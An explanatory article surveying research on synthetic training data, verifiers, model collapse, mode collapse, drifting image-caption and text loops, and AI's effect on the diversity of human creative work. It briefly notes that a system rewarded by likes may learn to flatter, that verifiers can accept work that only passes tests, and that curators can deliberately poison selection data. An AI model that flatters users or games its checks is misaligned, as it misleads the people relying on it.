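A verifier is useful because a model can often produce a right answer without being able to pick it out. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe a matrix, or table of figures, and ordinary software can calculate them exactly. When the network gave a single answer, it was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it listed 50 likely answers, at least one was that accurate for 60% of the matrices, but the one it ranked first was that accurate for only 19%.

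The verifier doesn't supply solutions, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. The verifier may also accept bad work. For example, a program can pass every test written for it and still fail on other input.

Training of this kind can also reduce variety. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on checked answers. The trained models were right more often on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when each model had many attempts per problem. Training had made the models use approaches that already worked more often and other approaches less often.

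Developers have taken the method much further in mathematics. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

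The strongest results of AI search under a strict check came in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

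These proofs weren't in the human literature, so the models did more than reproduce their training data. But they had learned from human mathematics, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding Claude's approach until near the end. The proofs therefore show how far search can go when a computer catches every false step, but not how much of the models' ability came from training on their own checked work. People also chose the problems, because a proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is important.

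### How good does the check have to be?

Most subjects have no proof checker, so it matters how many mistakes a verifier can make before it stops being useful. Feng and colleagues answered this for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as

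p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without a verifier, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit on the model's error rate is 50%. A verifier that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the limit to 75%. If the model is wrong 70% of the time, 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones survive out of every 100. With unlimited data, even this poor data set is enough, because a new model learns the rule that most of the examples follow. If the error rate is above the limit, the new model learns the opposite of the truth.

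Real data sets are limited, which makes the change less abrupt. In simulations with one fairly weak verifier, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than one trained on more. Up to that point, extra data reduced the effect of chance, but beyond it the model was probably learning the verifier's mistakes.

The eigenvalue experiment shows how much a verifier can help. The researchers trained their first network on 200,000 correct examples. New networks trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the first one. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new networks started to beat the first one when the verifier kept every right answer and rejected roughly half of the wrong ones.

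According to the formula, such a lax verifier shouldn't have worked for a network that was wrong 80% of the time. It likely worked in part because many of the "wrong" answers were near misses. Two thirds of the network's answers were within 2% of the correct value, so even some of the rejected ones carried useful information.

Feng and colleagues then tried news summaries, which have no single right answer. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2, on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. The best selection method compared each of the model's summaries with the professional one and kept the eighth that shared the most words. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the human summaries. This shows what an excellent check could achieve, but the method doesn't reduce the human work because it still requires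 a professional summary of every article.

They also used a newer model, Llama 3, to choose the summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its choices were about as useful for training as a random selection. Llama 2 did better when it chose among its own summaries, keeping those it could predict most easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that these were easy to learn from, and point out that the loop also included articles the first model had never seen.

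### Ten generations of filtered text

The students who learned an alien language kept its words distinct only when a filter removed ambiguous ones or when they had to communicate. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether a similar pressure would protect AI-written text. They used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and started with 50,000 passages, mostly human writing. They ran each version of the experiment five times, for ten generations each time.

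In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, each continuing a short prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these passages to produce the next generation, so errors could pass between generations only through the text. One version of the experiment kept all the passages, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% scored most useful. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored usefulness by testing whether a reader could get answers from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

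The main measure was how well form matched meaning. "The cook handed a plate to the waiter" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" describe similar events and have the same grammatical structure. "The waiter received a plate from the cook" describes the first event again in a different structure. The researchers compared many pairs of sentences and calculated how strongly similarity in meaning went with similarity in structure. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. Human writing scored 0.43 on average. The results for LLaMA-2 were:

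| Generation | No filter | Random 70% | Most useful 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The rise in the first three generations is surprising because the usual accounts of model collapse predict only decline. The models may simply have been removing irregularities in human text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another series from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They conclude that language first becomes more systematic through repeated learning and then, without pressure to communicate, loses that structure. But the small rise from regular text supports this account less strongly than the later fall does.

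Random filtering made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the content of the useful passages rather than from having fewer passages. Filtering for usefulness also preserved variety. The researchers measured how evenly the text used 50 kinds of grammatical construction. After ten generations, unfiltered text was as varied as if it used about 9 constructions equally often, compared with about 19 for the most useful passages. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was the cook who left," which depend on context, were among the first constructions to disappear from unfiltered text, while plain statements lasted much longer.

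Other changes resembled those in the human chains. Irregular verbs became regular, starting with rare ones: "wrung" turned into "wringed" within three generations, while "went" mostly survived. Filtering for usefulness slowed this but didn't stop it. By the tenth generation, the filtered text had kept its structure but had become more regular than human writing, both in its verbs and in the match between form and meaning.

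Guo and colleagues also report that the Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82 and treat this as evidence of narrowing. The exponent measures how quickly word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest. At 1.07, the thousandth most common word occurs about 1/1,600 as often as the first, and at 0.82 about 1/290 as often. A lower exponent means that words are used more evenly, which would normally suggest more variety. Narrowing could still have occurred if many rare words disappeared, and the exponent did fall furthest at the sampling setting that lost the most constructions. But a count of distinct words would be better evidence.

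The experiment has other limits. The researchers measured the match between form and meaning, and the variety of constructions, only in English. The models are small and old by current standards, and no one had a conversation with them. The usefulness score combined three tests, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. The scorer was a language model trained largely on human text. A scorer from a different family gave nearly the same result (0.47), which makes it less likely that the filter merely selected text resembling the scorer's own. Neither scorer could check a passage against events in the world, though both could reject a confusing one.

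### Rewritten text in pretraining

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict enormous amounts of text. Developers now add synthetic text to this stage on purpose. A model may rewrite existing web pages in a clearer style or write new textbook passages from what it already knows.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these approaches by training more than 1,000 models. Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse on many kinds of writing. Bigger models didn't necessarily produce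 better training text than a model with about 8 billion parameters.

A rewritten page keeps facts and ideas from a human page, whereas a textbook passage written from memory can contain only what the model has already learned. Developers can also check a rewrite against its source. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this for its model Kimi K2, and its 2025 technical report compares training on rewrites with repeating the original texts. A version trained ten times on the same factual texts answered 24% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while a version trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered 29%.

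Both studies show that synthetic text can be an efficient way to teach a model what human text contains. But they cover only a single round of synthetic data, so they don't test what happens when later models learn from text that earlier models rewrote.

Developers add these rewrites knowingly, but other synthetic text reaches them unlabeled. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied this case for a model that sorts items into two classes. In each round, a fixed share of new items carries the previous model's labels, and the rest carry correct ones. The usual method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data. Amin and colleagues proved that this method can stop improving once more than half of the labels are synthetic, because wrong labels then tend to outnumber correct ones wherever the previous model was wrong. Feng and colleagues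 found the same 50% limit for data without a verifier.

With unlimited computing time, other methods can still learn the right rule at any level of contamination below 100%. This is possible partly because the learner is allowed to consult its earlier models. In this setup, a label that contradicts the previous model must be correct, so the learner can use it to fix that model's errors. On the real web, such a label could also be a human mistake.

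### When people choose what they like

For pictures and stories, the usual check is whether somebody likes them. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user chooses one to enlarge. At least one large data set consists of these favorites, and a model can be trained on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when this cycle of generating, selecting and training repeats, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

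Suppose a model draws landscapes and portraits equally often, and each user chooses between two random pictures. If a user who sees one of each picks the landscape 60% of the time, and the next model trains only on the chosen pictures, the share of landscapes goes from s to

s + 0.2 × s(1 − s).

That raises it from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and almost 99% after twenty. The portraits nearly disappear, even though 40% of choices between the two kinds favor them.

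Ferbach and colleagues proved the general result for a model that can represent any distribution. The average preference score rises toward the highest score in the first model's output, and differences in score vanish. Pictures that tie for the top score keep their relative proportions. If users cared only whether a picture was sharp, for example, sharp landscapes and sharp portraits would both survive. By the same reasoning, a verifier that accepts all correct proofs equally need not favor one kind of correct proof. With finite samples, some kinds would still be lost by chance, as in the copying model.

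The researchers tested this on small photographs in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, the model produced 50,000 pictures, and the researchers kept 2,500 to train the next version. When they favored airplanes, airplanes came to dominate the output. In another run, they favored any picture that a classifier could label with confidence. The proportions of the categories became more and more uneven even though this rule didn't target any category, apparently because some categories are easier to label.

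Real pictures limited the damage. When they made up two thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly even, and the average score still rose for a time before leveling off. Similarly, in the landscape example, if two thirds of each training set are real pictures and half of those are landscapes, the share of landscapes settles at about 52.5%.

Software supplied the preferences in these experiments, in place of people. The experiments show that repeated selection increases whatever the selector rewards, but whether the pictures became better depends on whether the viewer shares the selector's preference for airplanes. Real users disagree with each other and get bored, which might slow the narrowing.

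Selection also gives power to whoever does it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies users who deliberately make misleading choices, for instance to damage a competitor's model. Adding real data helped bring the model back toward the original distribution, but a limited amount wasn't enough to defend against these attacks.

The theory so far assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model's output, and identifies drifting preferences as a risk in addition to the loss of diversity. This resembles the worry that anime fans can't judge anime from outside because they learned their taste from it. If preferences drift, a rising approval score could mean that the pictures improved or that the audience got used to them. Researchers could distinguish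 the two by also showing the pictures to people who hadn't seen the earlier ones.

### Learning from consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argue that AI systems should depend much less on human judgment. They think a system trained to imitate people can become competent but will rarely surpass them. If experts rate its answers, it can't discover a strategy the experts fail to appreciate. They want AI systems to act in the world over long periods and learn from what happens.

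Silver and Sutton distinguish between judging an action in advance and measuring its result. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that it will taste good is prejudging it. A person who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted provides what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. A health assistant could likewise learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

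Silver and Sutton also draw on history. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's laws. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. Without such testing, they write, an AI system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Leonardo made a similar point about pictures when he advised painters to go to the fountain, meaning nature.

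Go and formal mathematics support the argument, but both give fast and unambiguous feedback. A Go program can finish millions of games in a few days, while the effects of a health assistant's advice may take months to appear, and many other things will have changed by then. AlphaProof also began with human proofs, so it combines human data with its own experience.

The reward might also be the wrong one. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit and likes, and a system that pursues likes may learn to flatter. They propose that users report how satisfied they are and that the system use those reports to adjust which signals it pursues. This would probably help with obvious failures, but it makes human preference the final standard again, with the problems that Ferbach and colleagues describe.

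A song has few, if any, measurable effects beyond those on its listeners. A songwriter can count how many people play it again or ask listeners whether it moved them. These responses are more informative than an expert's prediction from the sheet music, but they are still a record of taste. Learning from experience therefore gives art a weaker check than it gives engineering.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One would expect this gap if models improve fastest where a test can reject their bad attempts. But part of the gap may come from measurement, because progress is hardest to detect on tasks without a clear test.

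Developers can try to narrow the gap by finding parts of an open-ended task that they can test. For example, a program could check whether the characters' ages and eye colors stay consistent throughout a novel. Training on that check should produce more consistent novels, but someone would still have to read them to judge whether they were good.

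## AI models that pass pictures and stories to each other

In the AI loops described so far, someone trains a new model in every round. Models that are already trained can also form a loop. One model describes a picture, another draws a new picture from the description, the first model then describes that picture, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Researchers call such models frozen because their parameters stay the same.

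Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran a loop of this kind 700 times, for 100 steps each. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture of a written scene. LLaVA, a language model that also accepts pictures as input, described it "in vivid, artistic terms" in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL drew the next picture from that caption alone. The researchers had a language model write 100 starting scenes, then replaced the least unusual ones over 2,000 rounds to make the set as varied as possible. They ran each scene at seven settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects the wording of the captions.

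One run began with a prompt about a prime minister poring over strategy documents during peace negotiations. According to the press release that Milton reproduces in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, the first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical library, and the last a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. The researchers, who call the resulting style "visual elevator music," sorted the 700 final captions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, cities at night, palaces and sports.

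### How much did the pictures converge?

The starting picture was bound to lose some of its influence. Each caption depends only on the picture before it, so if chance can eventually lead from any scene to any other, the share of time a very long run spends on each motif won't depend on where it started. Chains of human learners lose the language they started with in a similar way. It's more interesting that these runs seemed to end up at the same few motifs within 100 steps.

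Hintze and colleagues measured how much each caption differed from the start of its run and from the caption before it. Neither measure can show convergence, since 100 runs could all move far from their starting points and still end in 100 different places. The evidence for convergence is in the final pictures, where the same kinds of bridge, lone tree and room with three tall windows recur.

The number 12 is less reliable. The researchers used a method that can divide a collection into any number of groups, and chose the number with a rule of thumb that stops where extra groups add little. The rule gave between 14 and 20 groups for single temperatures, but 12 for all the temperatures together. A collection can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts, so the number of groups isn't a literal count of motifs. The groups also differ in breadth. Four are kinds of grand or formal interior,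 while another covers both landscapes and animals. Sorting the captions from the first step in the same way would better show how much variety the runs lost.

A 50-word caption also leaves out most of a picture. The researchers tried longer captions, but their measure of distance couldn't fairly compare long texts with short ones. The instruction given to the model also partly determines what can drift. An instruction to write vividly and artistically may by itself favor dramatic light and grand rooms. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop in which the captions had to focus on a person's activity or emotion. The people in the pictures tended to get younger, and when the subject was an emotion, more of them looked female.

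Hintze and colleagues also paired four image generators with four captioning models and ran each pair 40 times. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much captions changed from one step to the next, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. This fits the idea that most of the content gets lost in the captions. But about 85% of the variance was due to neither choice, and these figures cover only the changes between steps, not where the runs ended.

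All of these were fairly small, freely available models. Larger commercial systems lose content too. In *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o described pictures and its DALL·E 3 redrew them for five rounds. Even when a game began with a single common object or animal, it vanished or turned into something else 26.4% of the time. Of 400 pairs of things placed side by side, 246 did not stay together in at least one of three games. The pairs that lasted in one company's system also tended to last in two others' (the correlations were about 0.5). Five rounds are too few to show whether such systems would end up drawing lighthouses and palaces, and newer ones may copy more faithfully.

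Hintze concluded that AI's creativity is "probably fairly limited," but the experiment is weak evidence for this because nobody asked the models to be original. Their task was to describe a picture and draw it again, and a pair of models that did this perfectly would have kept the prime minister at his desk for all 100 steps. Accuracy failed first, and diversity fell because the errors in different runs were biased in the same direction. People doing the same task would also make biased errors, and without a matched chain of people we can't tell whether they would have kept more variety.

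Hintze also argues that AI is good at producing something new but bad at recognizing what is interesting. The loop had no step for rejecting a dull picture or comparing it with the original. Showing the captioning model the original picture in every round would test how much of the drift comes from discarding old material.

The motifs may not be permanent. In some runs of up to 1,000 steps, the pictures suddenly switched to another generic motif after several hundred steps, though the researchers didn't analyze longer runs systematically. A motif can look permanent in a short experiment even if most runs would eventually leave it. If each run had a 0.3% chance of leaving its motif at each step, about 74% of runs would still be on the same motif after 100 steps, but only 5% would be after 1,000.

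### Stories retold 50 times

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) did the same with text alone. They started with 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, and passed each one through a chain of 50 copies of the same language model. In each chain, the model was told either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. They tested six models and ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, for a total of 1,800 chains.

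The researchers measured how toxic, how positive, how difficult and how long the texts were. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the score after 50 steps from the score at the start:

final score = I + s × initial score.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings the score closer to the fixed value I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|. For example, if a text's difficulty after 50 steps, in years of schooling, is 4 + 0.6 × its initial difficulty, the attractor is at 10 years and has a strength of 0.4. A text that starts at 20 years would be at 16 after 50 steps and 13.6 after another 50.

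The attractors were stronger when the instruction constrained the models less. They were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when models rephrased it. This makes sense because a model that has to preserve a text's meaning can't change it much in one step. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost zero, probably because developers train models to avoid rude language. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

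An attractor is strong in this sense when the texts' final scores depend little on their initial scores. If the two were unrelated, s would be zero and the strength would be 1, even if the final texts differed widely from each other. With the Llama 3 models, positivity split into two groups, which a single attractor describes poorly.

A model's first answer was also a poor guide to the later ones. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Developers usually test one answer at a time, so they would miss this reversal.

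### Different models, similar answers

Models can also produce similar work without any contact. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot, collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

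The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The original paper reported that 25 models' answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver." Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reexamined this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), using answers from 43 models that the original team had shared. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, alongside dozens of other rare images. A single dominant image is arguably more uniform than two clusters, but time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

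Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the baseline used to judge the similarity scores. A score of 0.8 looks extreme next to the 0.11 or so for answers to unrelated requests. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they typically score about 0.7 even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a setting meant to increase variety, so the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

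Nobody has compared the models with people on these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing service, but dropped the data because they suspected AI had written most of the answers. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

### How training narrows the answers

The narrowing is easy to see in simple requests. Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*. A major cause is post-training, in which developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

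In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked diversity through the published versions of Olmo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. One version first learned from 2.3 million worked answers by two other AI models and lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that step. A second version started from that narrowed model but learned from a wider range of sources, which reduced the loss to 38%. It then lost another 23 percentage points when trained on preferred and rejected answers. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Versions that skipped these steps and learned only by reinforcement, from rewards for their own answers, kept 93%.

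Diversity fell partly because there were fewer wrong answers. Removing wrong answers accounted for more than half of the loss on one set of programming problems, but on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted. In creative writing, the 16 stories went from being as varied as about seven distinct stories to being as varied as fewer than three. Yet an AI judge preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording of the first version's stories became more varied while their content became more similar, so counting different words would have given the false impression that diversity had increased.

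Human taste may explain part of this. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. They then worked out what happens when a model learns from such ratings. Among equally good answers, training raises each one's original probability to the power

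γ = 1 + α/β,

where α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a base model calls time a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. If γ is 3, the shares become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. A mild preference can nearly eliminate an answer that nobody considers worse.

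Users can recover some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for all possible answers works about as well. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

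Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone. They mainly tested switching off a model's written reasoning, so their results reveal little about whether rewording the request would help. But Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, did test prompts that ask for variety, and these reduced the loss of diversity without eliminating it. In their own solution, the model learns during pretraining to write a short note on a text's topic and other features before the text itself. Post-training then changes how it writes from a note but not which notes it tends to choose. This cut the loss by up to a factor of six. Ordinary methods don't always make a model's output less varied, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than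 the text they should imitate, and that further fine-tuning can correct both too much variety and too little.

### Why people mistake this for model collapse

Model collapse damages the model itself, so repeating a prompt to Shumailov and colleagues' ninth language model wouldn't have restored what earlier generations had lost. In a loop of frozen models, only the pictures and stories change. Stable Diffusion XL would probably draw another politician if it were given the prime minister's scene again, however many sitting rooms it had drawn since. Such a loop can also return to a motif it has left. A model can keep choosing Wednesday even outside a loop.

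Model collapse is easily confused with "mode collapse," a model's habit of repeating a few answers, partly because the names differ by only one letter. Both reduce variety and remove rare items first, so a reader who sees only the bland output can't tell which has happened.

Springer and colleagues found that, in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied with size among post-trained models. If AI-written text in the pretraining data were the main cause of the lack of variety, the base models' stories should have lacked variety too.

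The two problems can still overlap. The version of Olmo 3 that lost 62% of its diversity in one step learned from other models' answers, as models do in the experiments on model collapse, but for only one round. Jiang and colleagues list AI-written training data and shared data sources as possible reasons why different companies' models sound alike. They leave the cause open because the companies don't publish enough about their training.

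## People who write and learn with AI

People who take ideas from the same AI model can end up with similar work even if they never see one another's. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this by asking 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. The first wrote alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of the writers who could ask GPT-4 for ideas did so. Another 600 people then rated the stories without being told at first who had used AI.

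Stories by people with access to one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness. Usefulness mainly meant how well a story suited its readers and could be developed into a published book. With five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Before writing, everyone took a creativity test that asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. People who did badly on the test gained the most from AI and caught up with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

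But the stories written with access to AI were more alike. Software scored each story from 0 to 100 on how close its meaning was to the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores in the group without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. These often-quoted percentages don't mean that the stories were 10% more alike.

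The narrowing in this experiment came from a shared source, GPT-4, rather than a loop, since nobody retrained the model and no writer saw another's story. A loop could follow if writers notice that AI improves their ratings. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that they would then have a reason to use it more, which could make stories even more alike.

### Does the effect hold up?

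Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese. AI again made individual stories more creative, especially those of less creative writers, and access to five AI suggestions made the stories less diverse. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a brainstorming study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people using ChatGPT came up with similar ideas.

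The size of the effect varies a lot with the task and the measure. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports an extreme case. A reanalysis of an earlier experiment on designing toys found that only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. Software counted an idea as unique if no other idea was close to it in meaning, so a different cutoff for closeness would give different percentages.

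In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) varied how people and AI divided the work of writing short stories or proposing hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars. Three sample answers from the AI model Qwen3 all involved some form of dark matter.

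The answers that Qwen3 wrote by itself received the highest average quality ratings and took people the least effort, but they also varied the least. This is a problem if people just want good work with little effort, because the easiest way to get it is to copy the model's answer.

The work was more varied when people and the model shared it. The arrangement closest to Doshi and Hauser's, in which the model supplied ideas and people did the writing, produced the most variety. If everyone worked this way, stories would be slightly less varied than unaided ones but hypotheses would be more varied, so AI ideas don't always narrow what people produce.

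Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the single model with a mixture of five models and gave them various personas to write as. This preserved more diversity in most arrangements. It's unclear from the experiment whether this was due to the mix of models or the personas, but the results suggest that newer models can still make people's work less diverse if everyone uses the same one in the same way.

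Most experiments give people only one or two AI suggestions. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) let participants keep working with the AI, and they gradually moved away from its first suggestions. This recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

### How AI can add variety

Diversity also depends on how many people use AI. Let x be the share who do. Let A be the average difference between two unaided works, B the average difference between two AI-assisted works, and C the average difference between one of each. Nguyen and colleagues show that the diversity of the whole collection is

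(1 − x)²A + x²B + 2x(1 − x)C.

Suppose the average difference between two works is 0.6 when both are unaided, 0.5 when both are AI-assisted, and 0.7 when only one is AI-assisted. As more people use AI, diversity rises from 0.6 to a peak of about 0.63 when a third of people use it, returns to 0.6 when two thirds do, and falls to 0.5 when everybody does. Several of the curves in the experiment had a similar peak. But Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing works from separate groups, so they didn't observe what happens when people choose for themselves whether to use AI.

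This may help explain why Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that AI increased the diversity of ideas in an online experiment first published in 2024. More than 800 people from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing some example ideas. In the comparison group, the examples came from earlier participants, and each new participant's idea could become an example for later ones. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written some of the examples.

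The researchers found that a small share of AI examples made little difference. A larger share made the ideas more varied and made their variety grow faster, but it didn't make individual ideas more creative.

Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who worked alone, whereas the comparison group in this study already saw other people's ideas. ChatGPT's examples added material from outside that chain of ideas. The ideas might eventually have become less varied if ChatGPT had supplied all the examples, or if it had learned from the participants.

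A person's contribution can also disappear later, as AI continues the work. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier research rarely varied the stage at which a person contributes or checked whether the contribution survives.

### After the AI is gone

People may keep some of a model's habits after they stop using it. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2026 research by Yiyong Zhou and three others in which people's ideas stayed more alike after they lost access to AI. The same four researchers reported a similar result in 2024, from a week-long experiment with 61 college students and a follow-up a month later. Students who used ChatGPT were more creative than the others only while they had it, but their ideas were still more alike afterward. This is worrying, but with so few students, the result needs a much larger replication.

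AI may also influence how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", in transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Speakers used these words noticeably more after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT was responsible, but it doesn't show how. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had written or edited, in which case their own vocabulary might not have changed. Such scripts are less likely in unscripted podcasts. Others may have learned the words from colleagues or AI-edited papers without using a chatbot themselves. Some of the words might have been coming into fashion anyway, although that would explain a gradual rise better than a sudden one.

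To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly give some people a chatbot for several months and record unscripted conversations with everyone in the study before and after. They would also need to measure vocabulary as a whole, because a person who starts saying "delve" but still says "explore" has a larger vocabulary than before.

### When AI supplies only the common answers

These experiments last for minutes or weeks, so researchers have used models to study what might happen over generations. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community that can learn either from the full range of human knowledge or from a cheaper AI that leaves out the least common knowledge. Peterson calls the possible result knowledge collapse, in which people have access to less and less of what was once known and no longer think the rest is worth looking for.

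Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people decide whether to buy a sample from the full curve, buy a cheaper AI sample, or do nothing. The AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is the curve estimated from the latest 100 samples.

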